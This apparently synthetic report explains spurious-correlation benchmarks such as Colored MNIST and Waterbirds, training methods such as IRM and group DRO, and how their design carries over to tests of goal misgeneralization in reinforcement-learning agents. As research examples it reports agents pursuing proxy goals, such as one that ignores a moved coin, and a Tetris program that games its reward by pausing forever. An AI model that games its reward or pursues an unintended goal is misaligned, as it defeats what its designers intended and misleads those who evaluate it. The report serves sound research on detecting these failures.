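# Using Spurious-Correlation Benchmarks to Design Tests of Goal Misgeneralization

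## Spurious correlations, shortcuts and goal misgeneralization

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association between a feature of the data and the correct answer that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. A classifier that scores well by relying on such a correlation fails when the correlation no longer holds. Researchers study this failure with benchmarks that deliberately include a spurious correlation. They train a classifier on images in which an unintended feature, such as color or background, predicts the label, and then test it on images in which that correlation doesn't hold.

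Goal misgeneralization is a related failure in agents, meaning systems that learn to act from rewards. The agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a goal other than the one its designer intended. Experimenters produce this failure in much the same way, by training the agent where an unintended goal earns the same reward as the intended one and then testing it where it doesn't. People who design or judge these experiments can therefore reuse much of the method of the supervised benchmarks, though not all of it.

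In this report, the intended feature is the one the designer wants a classifier to use, and the intended goal is the one the designer wants an agent to pursue. A proxy feature or proxy goal is an unintended one that works as well, or nearly as well, in training.

### Why training picks up the wrong feature

In supervised learning a program receives examples, each an input $x$ with its label $y$, and searches for a function $f$ that predicts the label from the input. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each error. Most training methods look for the function with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

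$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

This principle is called empirical risk minimization (ERM), where "risk" is the statistical term for expected loss. The formula does not distinguish between a feature that determines the label and one that merely accompanies it, since using either can lower the average loss.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Most pictures of cows show green pastures, and most pictures of camels show deserts. A network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it will fail on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

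The same paper has a numerical example that shows how much a spurious variable can improve prediction. A quantity $X_1$ varies at random with variance $\sigma^2$. The target $Y$ equals $X_1$ plus noise, also of variance $\sigma^2$. A third quantity, $X_2$, equals $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. So $X_1$ is a cause of the target, while $X_2$ is an effect of it with little added noise. When $\sigma^2$ is 10, the best prediction from $X_1$ alone has a mean squared error of 10. The best prediction from both puts a weight of 1/11 on $X_1$ and 10/11 on $X_2$, and has an error of about 0.9. ERM minimizes training error, so it selects the second predictor. If an intervention then sets $X_2$ to a million, which is one of the changes the paper allows, the second predictor is off by roughly 900,000, while the first is as accurate as before.

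Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation, such as the one with $X_2$, spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. That judgment depends on where someone will use the predictor, and a single pool of shuffled training data gives no basis for it. Data from several sources can help. For example, if cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, the link between cows and grass varies while the shape of a cow does not. Papers in this line of work call each source an "environment", but this report calls it a domain because "environment" already has a meaning for agents. Experimenters also create domains artificially. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) generates training sets for text classifiers that differ in the strength of the spurious correlation.

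### Shortcuts and underspecification

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gave the general phenomenon its usual name. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions. In its simplest example, a small fully connected network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new images of the same kind well, but its performance falls to random guessing when the experimenters control for location, because it learned the objects' locations rather than their shapes.

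At least three rules classify the training images correctly. A network can go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. The usual test of a classifier, on held-out examples from the training distribution, cannot distinguish these rules because all three give the right answer there too. Distinguishing them requires a test distribution that differs in the right way. Randomizing the size of the objects, for example, would expose a network that counts white pixels but not one that goes by location. Passing a test therefore rules out only the proxies that the test varied.

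When several rules fit the training data equally well, the rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias, the set of assumptions built into the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimization method. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have learned the location shortcut. The designer intended the network to sort the images by shape, as most people would, but nothing in the training set favors shape over location.

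D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this indeterminacy in practical systems in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. To detect underspecification, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, then ran stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs designed to probe one particular behavior. They did this for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, and in every application they found models that performed equally well on the ordinary test but differently on the stress tests.

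D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older explanation of such failures, in which the training data favor the wrong feature. They call this a structural failure. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on surgical ink markings around lesions that doctors had judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that is not in the photograph, so the best possible predictor for that data has to use the ink. The example with $X_1$ and $X_2$ is also a structural failure, since any method that simply minimizes the pooled loss will use $X_2$. The stars and moons are a case of underspecification, because a rule based on shape would have reached the same training loss as the rule based on location.

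If a benchmark's proxy feature predicts the label better than the intended feature does, following the proxy lowers the training loss, so a classifier that does so reveals little about the inductive bias of this kind of network. If the two features predict equally well, the outcome reflects both inductive bias and chance, so the experimenter needs to train with several seeds before drawing any conclusion about the method.

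### From labels to rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to the field explains the basic terms in more detail than this section does. The environment is the world the agent acts in, and a state is a complete description of it at one moment. The agent receives an observation, which may leave out part of the state, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state onward, and the return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards counting for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. Many research environments use a program to generate their layouts, and each generated instance, such as a single maze, is called a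 level.

The standard method draws training levels from a fixed distribution and maximizes the average return over them. Like average loss in ERM, average return does not measure why the agent succeeds. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1, and that one level in a hundred is a counterexample, where following the proxy earns less than the intended goal would. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly on every level then falls at most 0.01 short of the best average return. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and a shortfall that small can easily be within its tolerance. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove more generally that if the share of such levels is no greater than this tolerance, some policy that pursues the proxy goal still counts as a solution. Their theorem shows that training may return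 such a policy, but whether it does again depends on inductive bias.

### Competent behavior toward the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) informally defines goal misgeneralization as the case in which an agent keeps its capabilities outside the training distribution but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's best-known demonstration, an agent learned a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. "Goal" here describes behavior, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) states explicitly that its own definition requires neither an internal representation of a goal nor any desire to reach it.

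Agents also fail in new situations for other reasons, the most common being loss of capability. Shah and colleagues show how this differs from goal misgeneralization, using a single agent trained to visit colored spheres in a certain order. The order changed from episode to episode, but in training a partner bot always visited the spheres correctly, so following the partner worked as well as finding out the order. At test, the experimenters substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent steered capably around the obstacles and followed this partner, repeatedly receiving negative rewards, even though its observations included past rewards. When the experimenters instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. Both are failures of generalization, but only following the wrong partner is goal misgeneralization.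 It also earned less reward than doing nothing or moving at random, which in this task usually ends with a reward of 0 or 1, well above what the agent got by following the wrong partner.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a practical reason to distinguish goal misgeneralization from failures of capability in agents that plan ahead. Such an agent might use one learned model of how the world responds to its actions and another of which outcomes bring reward. A better model of the world should reduce failures of capability. But if the model of reward is systematically biased, the same improvement makes the agent more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

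Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the test situation, a condition that Langosco and colleagues do not impose. In the sphere task, the agent would have to be able to get around obstacles and also discover the right order without a reliable partner. A measurement that establishes that the agent has these abilities is a capability control. Without one, an agent that appears to have chosen the wrong goal may simply lack the ability to achieve the intended goal.

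The other failure to keep separate is reward misspecification, where the reward was already wrong in training. Geirhos and colleagues mention a program that was supposed to learn Tetris but learned to pause the game so it would never lose. They list the case under shortcut learning in agents, but it differs from the stars and moons example, where every label was correct. Goal misgeneralization is closer to that example because the agent learns the wrong rule even though the reward is correct in every training episode. Langosco and colleagues offer a simple test to distinguish the two failures. They score the unwanted behavior with the training reward, which gives a high score if the reward was misspecified and a poor one if the goal misgeneralized. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they leave open how poor the score must be, so an experimenter has to choose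 a threshold and defend it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers it entirely possible for both failures to occur together, with an agent misgeneralizing from a reward that was already imperfect.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, except that it concerns shortcut reward functions rather than shortcut policies. An agent that has memorized a sequence of turns through a maze has a shortcut policy and will fail when the walls change. If an agent can instead find its way around new walls to the wrong corner, it has learned something more general, which a list of its individual moves would not show. Langosco and colleagues argue that capability and goal are hard to separate in a classifier, whereas in reinforcement learning they correspond roughly to an understanding of how the environment works and of what it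 rewards. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization more broadly, so that it covers any learning system.

### The shared design

Underneath these differences the experiments have one structure. Two features, or two goals, agree in training, and a test then separates them.

| Task | Intended | Proxy | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and moons | Shape | Location | Each shape has its own corners | Location no longer predicts shape |
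| Colored spheres | Visit in the rewarded order | Follow the partner | Partner takes the right order | Partner takes a wrong order |
| Coin game | Reach the coin | Reach the end of the level | Coin lies at the end | Coin lies at a random place |

The experimenter still has to measure which of the two the learner followed, and a low score is not enough to tell. With location randomized, a network that classifies by location gets about half the stars and moons right, but so does a network that fails simply because the new images are unfamiliar. If the experimenter instead puts every star where the moons used to be and every moon where the stars used to be, the first network gets everything wrong and the second still gets about half right. A low return is ambiguous in the same way, because an agent can miss the coin by getting stuck at the first obstacle or by running past the coin. The experimenter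 has to record where the agent went and show separately that it could have reached the coin.

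## Making a wrong feature predict the label: Colored MNIST

In the Colored MNIST benchmark, the shortcut fits the training images better than the intended rule does, whereas in the stars and moons task the two fit equally well. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits, to test whether a training method can ignore a feature that predicts the label well in training but not elsewhere. The dataset depends on only a few probabilities, so an experimenter can calculate in advance what a classifier will score if it uses color or if it uses the digit.

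### The recipe

The task is to sort images into two classes. Each image goes through three steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label $\tilde{y}$, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip the preliminary label with probability 0.25 to get the final label $y$.
3. Flip the final label with probability $p_e$ to get a color code $z$, then color the digit red if $z$ is 1 and green if $z$ is 0.

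The domains differ only in $p_e$, which is 0.2 in the first training domain, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test domain. The classifier trains on the colored images and their final labels.

The intended feature is the class of the digit, low or high, and the proxy feature is the color. Because the flips in step 2 are random, nobody can tell from the shape of a digit whether its label is one of the flipped ones. Even a perfect reader of digits is therefore right only 75% of the time. The accuracy of each rule follows directly from the recipe:

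| Rule | First training domain | Second training domain | Training average | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by the color | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

This is a reversed test, meaning the proxy usually predicts the wrong label. A score far below 50% is strong evidence that the network follows the proxy, as it is when the stars and moons trade places.

The experimenter colors each image according to the final label, after the flip, so the color carries information about the flip that the digit lacks. If the experimenter used the preliminary label instead, color would match the final label in only 65% of the images in the first domain and 70% in the second, and it would not help a classifier that already read the digits correctly.

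### Why the best training prediction follows color

A classifier sees both features and could combine them, so comparing 75% with 85% does not yet show what it should do. The cases that matter are those where the two disagree. Take a green 7. The digit points to label 1 and the color to label 0. The two labels are about equally common, and for a given final label the digit and the color err independently, so their odds multiply. The digit gives odds of 3 to 1 for label 1. The color, which is right in 85% of the pooled training images, gives odds of 17 to 3 for label 0. Together they give

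$$\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)} = \frac{3}{1}\times\frac{3}{17} = \frac{9}{17},$$

so the probability of label 1 is 9/26, or about 35%. The best guess for a green 7 is label 0, the one that matches the color. This also holds within each training domain. When digit and color disagree, the color is right 57% of the time in the first domain and 75% of the time in the second.

The digit still affects how confident the classifier should be. For a red 7, where both features point to label 1, the odds of that label are 17 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. A loss function that penalizes misplaced confidence therefore pushes the network to learn the digits, even though the digit never changes the best guess.

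### Results and controls

Arjovsky and colleagues trained a fully connected network ten times with each method and reported the average accuracy. Their own method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), is meant to make the network use only features whose relation to the label is the same in all training domains.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
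| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores color (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

The ERM network scores far below chance at test, as a network that relies mainly on color should. In the control (the grayscale row), the same kind of network, trained on labels with 25% noise, learns to classify the digits almost as well as possible. So neither the noise nor the difficulty of reading handwriting explains ERM's failure on colored images.

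The grayscale network's success does not show that the network trained on colored images had learned to recognize digits at all, because they are different networks. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) repeated the experiment in *Fishr* and also tested the color-trained network on gray digits. Their ERM network scored 86.4% in training and 14.0% on the colored test images, but 71.0% when the same test digits were gray. It could recognize the digits but relied on color when color was available. The gray test is close to a capability control for a classifier.

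ERM scores 87.4% in training, although no rule based only on the digit class and the color can be expected to exceed 85%. The network has likely memorized some of the flipped labels from details of individual images, which would raise its accuracy on those images without giving it a better rule. Memorization would also disturb its predictions on new images, which fits the test score of 17.1%. A network that read every digit correctly would reach that score if it followed the digit instead of the color in about 11% of the cases where the two disagree.

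The excess seems to depend on training details. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) recreated the dataset and got 84.9% in training and 10.5% at test with ERM, almost exactly what a rule using only color would score. An experimenter who calculates these reference scores beforehand can notice such differences, which would be hidden if the experimenter only compared two methods.

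### What a second training domain adds

In the first domain, the digit matches the label 75% of the time and the color matches it 80% of the time, so data from that domain alone gives no reason to trust color less than the digit. In the second domain, the digit still matches the label 75% of the time, but the color matches it 90% of the time. This change is a reason to distrust color, even though it predicts the label better than the digit in both domains, because a relation that changes between two domains may well change again in a third.

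The evidence comes from the difference between the domains, so a second domain with the same color probability would add none. Pooling the images destroys this evidence, and splitting the pool at random cannot recover it because both halves would follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that splitting the data by some arbitrary variable can be worse, because it may create new spurious correlations and break the stable relation that the method is supposed to find.

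A training method also has to make use of this difference. Ahuja and colleagues found that ERM had a test accuracy of about 10% to 11% whether it was trained on the first domain, the second or both. They also tried a robust method that minimizes the loss in whichever training domain is currently worst, and it reached only 15.2%. Color predicts the label with at least 80% accuracy in every training domain, while the digit predicts it with 75% accuracy, so relying on color is better even in the worst domain.

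All of this assumes that relations that hold steady in training will also hold at test. Colored MNIST is built to make that true, but with real-world data the experimenter has to argue for it.

### The IRM penalty

IRM divides a classifier into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an image into features, and a function $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. It accepts a representation only if the same $w$ is optimal in every training domain. For the usual loss functions, this means images with the same features must have the same average label in every domain. The digit class meets this condition, since 75% of high digits have label 1 in both domains. Digit and color together do not, because the probability that a green 7 has label 1 is 43% in the first domain and 25% in the second.

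Searching for such a representation directly is difficult, because every candidate requires a separate optimization in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore used a simpler version, IRMv1. The network $\Phi$ now produces the prediction itself as a single score, and $w$ is just a number that multiplies the score, fixed at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

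Here $R^e$ is the average loss in domain $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The gradient in the second term measures whether the loss in that domain would fall if all scores became slightly larger or smaller. If it would, the classifier is not yet the best for that domain, and the penalty grows.

With squared error as the loss, ERM finds a classifier that weights color to suit the average correlation of 85%. This classifier is underconfident in the 90% domain, where making all its scores about 7% larger would minimize the loss. It is overconfident in the 80% domain, where the scores should be about 8% smaller. The gradient is therefore nonzero in both domains, so the classifier incurs a penalty. A classifier that uses only the digit, with the confidence that 75% accuracy justifies, has a gradient of zero in both domains.

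The reported success of IRM depended on tuning. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reports that the original experiment chose the settings for IRM partly by performance in the test domain, which a method of this kind is not supposed to use, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. Kamath and colleagues instead ran both methods 100 times with random settings and squared error. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original problem. But the network that did best on the IRMv1 training objective did notably worse at test than a classifier that always outputs zero.

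Other replications also give reason for caution about the exact figure. Ramé and colleagues, who kept the original settings, got 65.6% at test, close to the original 66.9%. Ahuja and colleagues averaged 62.8% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Ramé and colleagues also tested their IRM network on gray digits. It scored 66.1%, nearly the same as on colored ones, so color had little effect on its overall accuracy. But the ERM network scored 71.0% on gray digits, so part of IRM's shortfall from the ideal 75% seems to come from being worse at the intended task.

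### The two-bit objection

Kamath and colleagues raise a deeper problem that remains even with unlimited data and perfect optimization. To study it, they reduce Colored MNIST to two bits of input. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The first bit, $X_1$, represents the digit class and differs from $Y$ with probability $\alpha$. The second bit, $X_2$, represents the color and differs from $Y$ with probability $\beta_e$. In the original benchmark, $\alpha$ is 0.25, and $\beta_e$ is 0.1 and 0.2 in training and 0.9 at test.

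This small version can be solved exactly. In the original setting, ERM finds a classifier whose prediction always follows the color bit, while both the full and simplified definitions of IRM find the classifier that uses only the digit bit. Kamath and colleagues also prove that, given any two domains with the same $\alpha$ and different $\beta_e$, further domains of this kind add no information. Two training domains are therefore enough to identify the invariant classifiers, provided the method applies the full definition.

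The simplified version can go wrong when the numbers change. Kamath and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and used training domains with $\beta_e$ equal to 0.2 and 0.25. The digit is now the stronger feature, with 90% accuracy against 80% and 75% for color. They compared the losses at test, where $\beta_e$ is again 0.9:

| Classifier | Test loss (half the squared error) |
|---|---|
| Full IRM | 0.18 |
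| ERM | 0.28 |
| Simplified IRM | 0.38 |
| Always output zero | 0.50 |

Here the simplified method relies on color more than ERM does, because its penalty measures only whether multiplying all scores by a common factor would lower the loss in each domain. The classifier the method selects is slightly too confident where digit and color agree, and not confident enough where they disagree. Larger scores would raise the loss in the first case and lower it in the second, and these effects cancel exactly for every value of $\beta_e$. The penalty is therefore zero in every domain, even though the classifier uses color. Adding more training domains with $\beta_e$ below 0.28 does not change this selection.

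In this example, the damage is to the classifier's confidence, while its accuracy is unchanged. The first three classifiers in the table all guess according to the digit, so each would score 90% at test, and measuring accuracy alone would show no difference between them. The outcome was also milder than the theory predicts with real networks and colored digits. IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss in this setting, though IRMv1 did worse relative to ERM when the network received the digit image and the overall color separately.

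Limited data causes a further difficulty, because samples from two domains will differ a little even if the relation is exactly the same in both. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing the flip probabilities of three training domains by at most 0.005. When applied strictly, the simplified method then rejected every useful classifier and returned the one that always outputs zero. In practice the penalty has to allow small differences, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its weight.

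A test designer needs to ask separately whether the training data contain enough information to identify the intended feature and whether a particular method uses that information. Poor results from IRM do not show that the information was missing.

### The role of label noise

The 25% of flipped labels might look like a detail added for realism, but they determine which rule is best in training. With the accuracy of color held at its training average of 85%, the calculation for a green 7 gives the following results for other amounts of noise:

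| Labels flipped | Accuracy of the digit rule | Digit is right when it disagrees with color |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% |
| 10% | 90% | 61% |
| 15% | 85% | 50% |
| 25% | 75% | 35% |

The best guess at the label follows the digit if fewer than 15% of labels are flipped, and the color if more are. Colored MNIST flips well over 15%, so ERM's failure here is structural in the sense of D'Amour and colleagues. A network that predicts from color is correctly optimizing the training objective, and a more powerful optimizer or a larger sample from the same domains would not make it use the digit instead.

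Ramé and colleagues tested this directly by leaving out the label flips. Color still predicted the label, but ERM scored 99.0% in training and 91.8% on the colored test images, where it had scored 14.0% when a quarter of the labels were flipped. It scored 95.0% on gray digits. The gap of about 3 points between the gray and colored scores suggests that color still had a small influence, even though a model that classified digits perfectly would not have needed it.

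Removing the label flips also reversed the ranking of the methods. Without them, IRM scored only 82.2% at test, almost 10 points below ERM. Fishr, another method that compares domains, did not have this weakness. Proposed by Ramé and colleagues, it penalizes differences between domains in how much the gradients of the loss vary from example to example. Applied to the whole network, it scored 71.2% at test with the flips and 93.6% without them. Anyone claiming that IRM resists spurious correlations better than ERM therefore needs to give the level of label noise in the test.

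This kind of noise is useful for comparing training methods, because it ensures that plain ERM will fail and that only a method with some other source of information can succeed. But it doesn't suit a study of inductive bias, which needs a proxy that predicts the label no better than the intended feature does. The same distinction applies to experiments with agents. If random errors in the reward make the proxy goal yield more reward than the intended one throughout training, an agent that pursues the proxy has optimized its reward correctly, and its behavior is little evidence of how it would choose between goals that yielded equal reward.

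### Other ways to produce the correlation

In the original Colored MNIST, color depends on the label, but correlations in collected data often arise in other ways. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) built variants of the dataset to test whether the source of the correlation matters. They trained models with ERM and IRM on between 1,000 and 60,000 images from two domains and evaluated them on a third.

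In the first variant, the correlation between color and label comes from selecting images. Every image gets a random color, and its label is the class of its digit, with no labels flipped. The experimenters then keep an image with high probability if its color matches its label and with low probability otherwise. Among the kept images, color matches the label 90% of the time in one training domain, 80% in the other and 10% at test, as in the original. But a classifier that reads the digit correctly gains nothing from color, so using color is not the best policy in training. ERM and IRM performed about equally well on this variant.

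In the second variant, the random flip of the label is a confounder, a hidden factor that affects both the label and the color. Images with flipped labels are colored green and the others red, but the color is wrong for 10% of images in one training domain, 20% in the other and 90% at test. IRM had a test error of about 45%, only slightly better than guessing, and ERM had about 70%. IRM also did better than ERM in a third variant, where color depends sometimes on the label and sometimes on the flip.

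In the confounded variant, a network can depend on color as a proxy even though color alone barely predicts the label, since low and high digits are about equally common. The best strategy in training is to read the digit and then reverse the answer if the image is green. An experimenter who only counted how often the network's answers matched the color would miss this dependence. Showing the network the same digit in both colors would reveal it, because the answer would change with the color.

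## Keeping a few counterexamples and scoring by group: Waterbirds

ERM fails on Colored MNIST because the proxy predicts the label better than the intended feature does. In the Waterbirds benchmark, the intended feature is the better predictor, and the training set contains a few counterexamples, images in which the proxy points to the wrong label. Networks trained with ERM still rely on the proxy. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced the dataset to study classifiers that do well on average but fail on rare kinds of examples.

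### Building the dataset

The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the proxy feature is the background. The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs labeled by species, each with a mask marking the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues labeled seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. The water scenes show oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo and broadleaf forests.

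In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class appear on their usual background and 5% on the other one. A group consists of all examples that share one combination of label and proxy feature, so there are four groups. *ExMap* (2024) lists their sizes:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
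| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |

Of the 4,795 training images, 240 are counterexamples that show landbirds on water or waterbirds on land. The dataset has no deliberately flipped labels, so a classifier that recognizes the birds can get every training image right, while one that relies on the background gets 95% right.

In the test set, half of the waterbirds and half of the landbirds are on each background. This makes the background uninformative and the rare groups large enough to measure. If the test set had the same proportions as the training set, only about 64 of its 1,284 waterbirds would be on land, and a measured accuracy of 60% in that group would have a standard error of about 6 points. With 642 images, the standard error is about 2 points.

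Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set in the same way and used it to choose training settings, which gives the experimenter information about the test that would not be available in an ordinary application. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses a different version of the data, in which the validation set is as skewed as the training set. It has only 13 waterbirds on land, so one image changes that group's accuracy by almost 8 points.

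### Average and worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For average accuracy, Sagawa and colleagues weight the accuracy on each of the four test groups by that group's share of the training set, because the balanced test set has different group proportions. The weighted average estimates the classifier's accuracy on a held-out test set with the same proportions as the training set.

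Three simple rules show how these measures differ:

| Rule | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Weighted average | Plain accuracy on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the bird | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go by the background | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 50% |
| Always answer "landbird" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 77% | 78% |

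The background rule classifies half of the balanced test images correctly and none in the worst group, yet its weighted average accuracy is 95%. Waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%, so misclassifying all of them lowers the average by just 1.2 points. Less extreme failures are even harder to see. A classifier with 99% accuracy in both common groups and 60% in both rare ones has a weighted average of about 97%.

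Low worst-group accuracy shows that something is wrong, but not which proxy is responsible. The background rule and the rule that always answers "landbird" both score 0% in their worst group, so telling them apart requires the scores for all four groups. An experimenter who suspects a particular proxy should therefore compare accuracy on the same class with and without it, for example on waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land.

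The average and the minimum are also extreme choices of test distribution. Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* that the worst-group score is the accuracy on a population made up entirely of the worst group. They propose choosing a reference mixture of groups and reporting the lowest accuracy over all mixtures within a distance $\delta$ of it. When $\delta$ is zero, this is the accuracy on the reference mixture, and when $\delta$ is large enough, it is the worst-group accuracy. Intermediate values suit an experimenter who expects the proxy to become less reliable but not to fail every time.

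### Training for the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on other photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds with ERM. After 300 passes through the data, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The network had presumably memorized some of the training counterexamples, and it had not learned a rule that worked equally well on new ones.

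They compared ERM with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimizes the average loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\theta$ are the network's parameters and $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, increases it when an example from that group has a high loss, and then adjusts the network in proportion to it. Training requires a group label for every image, so the experimenter has to know the proxy in advance. The network itself receives only the image, both in training and at test.

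The robust method that failed on Colored MNIST also minimized the worst loss, but color was the better predictor in every domain it trained on. The groups in Waterbirds separate the counterexamples from the other images. A classifier that relies only on the background gets every image wrong in two of the four groups, so minimizing the worst group's loss discourages the shortcut.

Sagawa and colleagues compared the methods under three training regimes. The first, the standard regime, applies only a weak penalty to large network weights. The second makes that penalty 10,000 times as strong. The third, early stopping, ends training after a single pass through the data.

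| Regime | Method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 100.0% | 60.0% | 97.3% |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Strong penalty | ERM | 35.7% | 21.3% | 95.7% |
| Strong penalty | Group DRO | 97.5% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping | ERM | 7.1% | 6.7% | 93.8% |
| Early stopping | Group DRO | 74.2% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

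The strong penalty and early stopping both keep the network from fitting every training image, so it misclassifies some of them. Under ERM, these errors fall mostly on the rare groups, because these groups contribute so little to the average loss. Group DRO prevents this by minimizing the loss of the worst group. On this dataset, measures that usually prevent overfitting therefore increase the network's reliance on the shortcut under ERM and help remove it under group DRO.

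The two test figures for ERM with early stopping alone show that the network relied on the background. The group with 6.7% accuracy must be one of the rare ones, because if it were a common group the average would be below 80%. The network must also have correctly classified at least 76% of the birds of that group's class on their usual background, or the average could not have reached 93.8%.

Once a network's loss on every training image is close to zero, both the average loss, which ERM minimizes, and the worst-group loss, which group DRO minimizes, are close to zero, so minimizing either one barely changes the network further. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO then does no better than ERM. Their results on two other datasets support this, since group DRO left worst-group accuracy at 41.1% on one and raised it by only 0.7 points on the other. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO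 raised it by 17 points under the standard regime. The final loss cannot explain that gain, but group DRO weights the images differently during training, which may lead to a different network.

Even with the strong penalty, the model overfit the smallest group most. Under group DRO, accuracy on that group fell by 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant chosen on the validation set. The best value, $C = 2$, adds 0.27 for the waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land, so training continues to focus on the small group after its measured loss has fallen. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

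Showing the rare images more often achieves much of the same effect. In a final comparison with more extensive tuning, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of 63.7% and group DRO reached 91.4%. A network trained with ordinary loss, but on batches drawn equally from all four groups, reached 88.0%. What a network learns from 56 counterexamples therefore depends heavily on how much weight they get in training and when training stops. The same may be true of what agents learn from rare training levels.

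### Correlations found in existing data

Sagawa and colleagues ran the same comparison on two datasets whose correlations were unintended. One of them, CelebA, consists of celebrity photographs, and the task is to decide whether the person has blond hair. Gender is the proxy feature. The smallest of the four groups, blond men, has 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the sentences often used negation to create a contradiction, so the words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" predict that label. The three labels, with and without such a word, make six groups. In the smallest group, the second sentence follows from the first despite containing a negation word. This group has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples.

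| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

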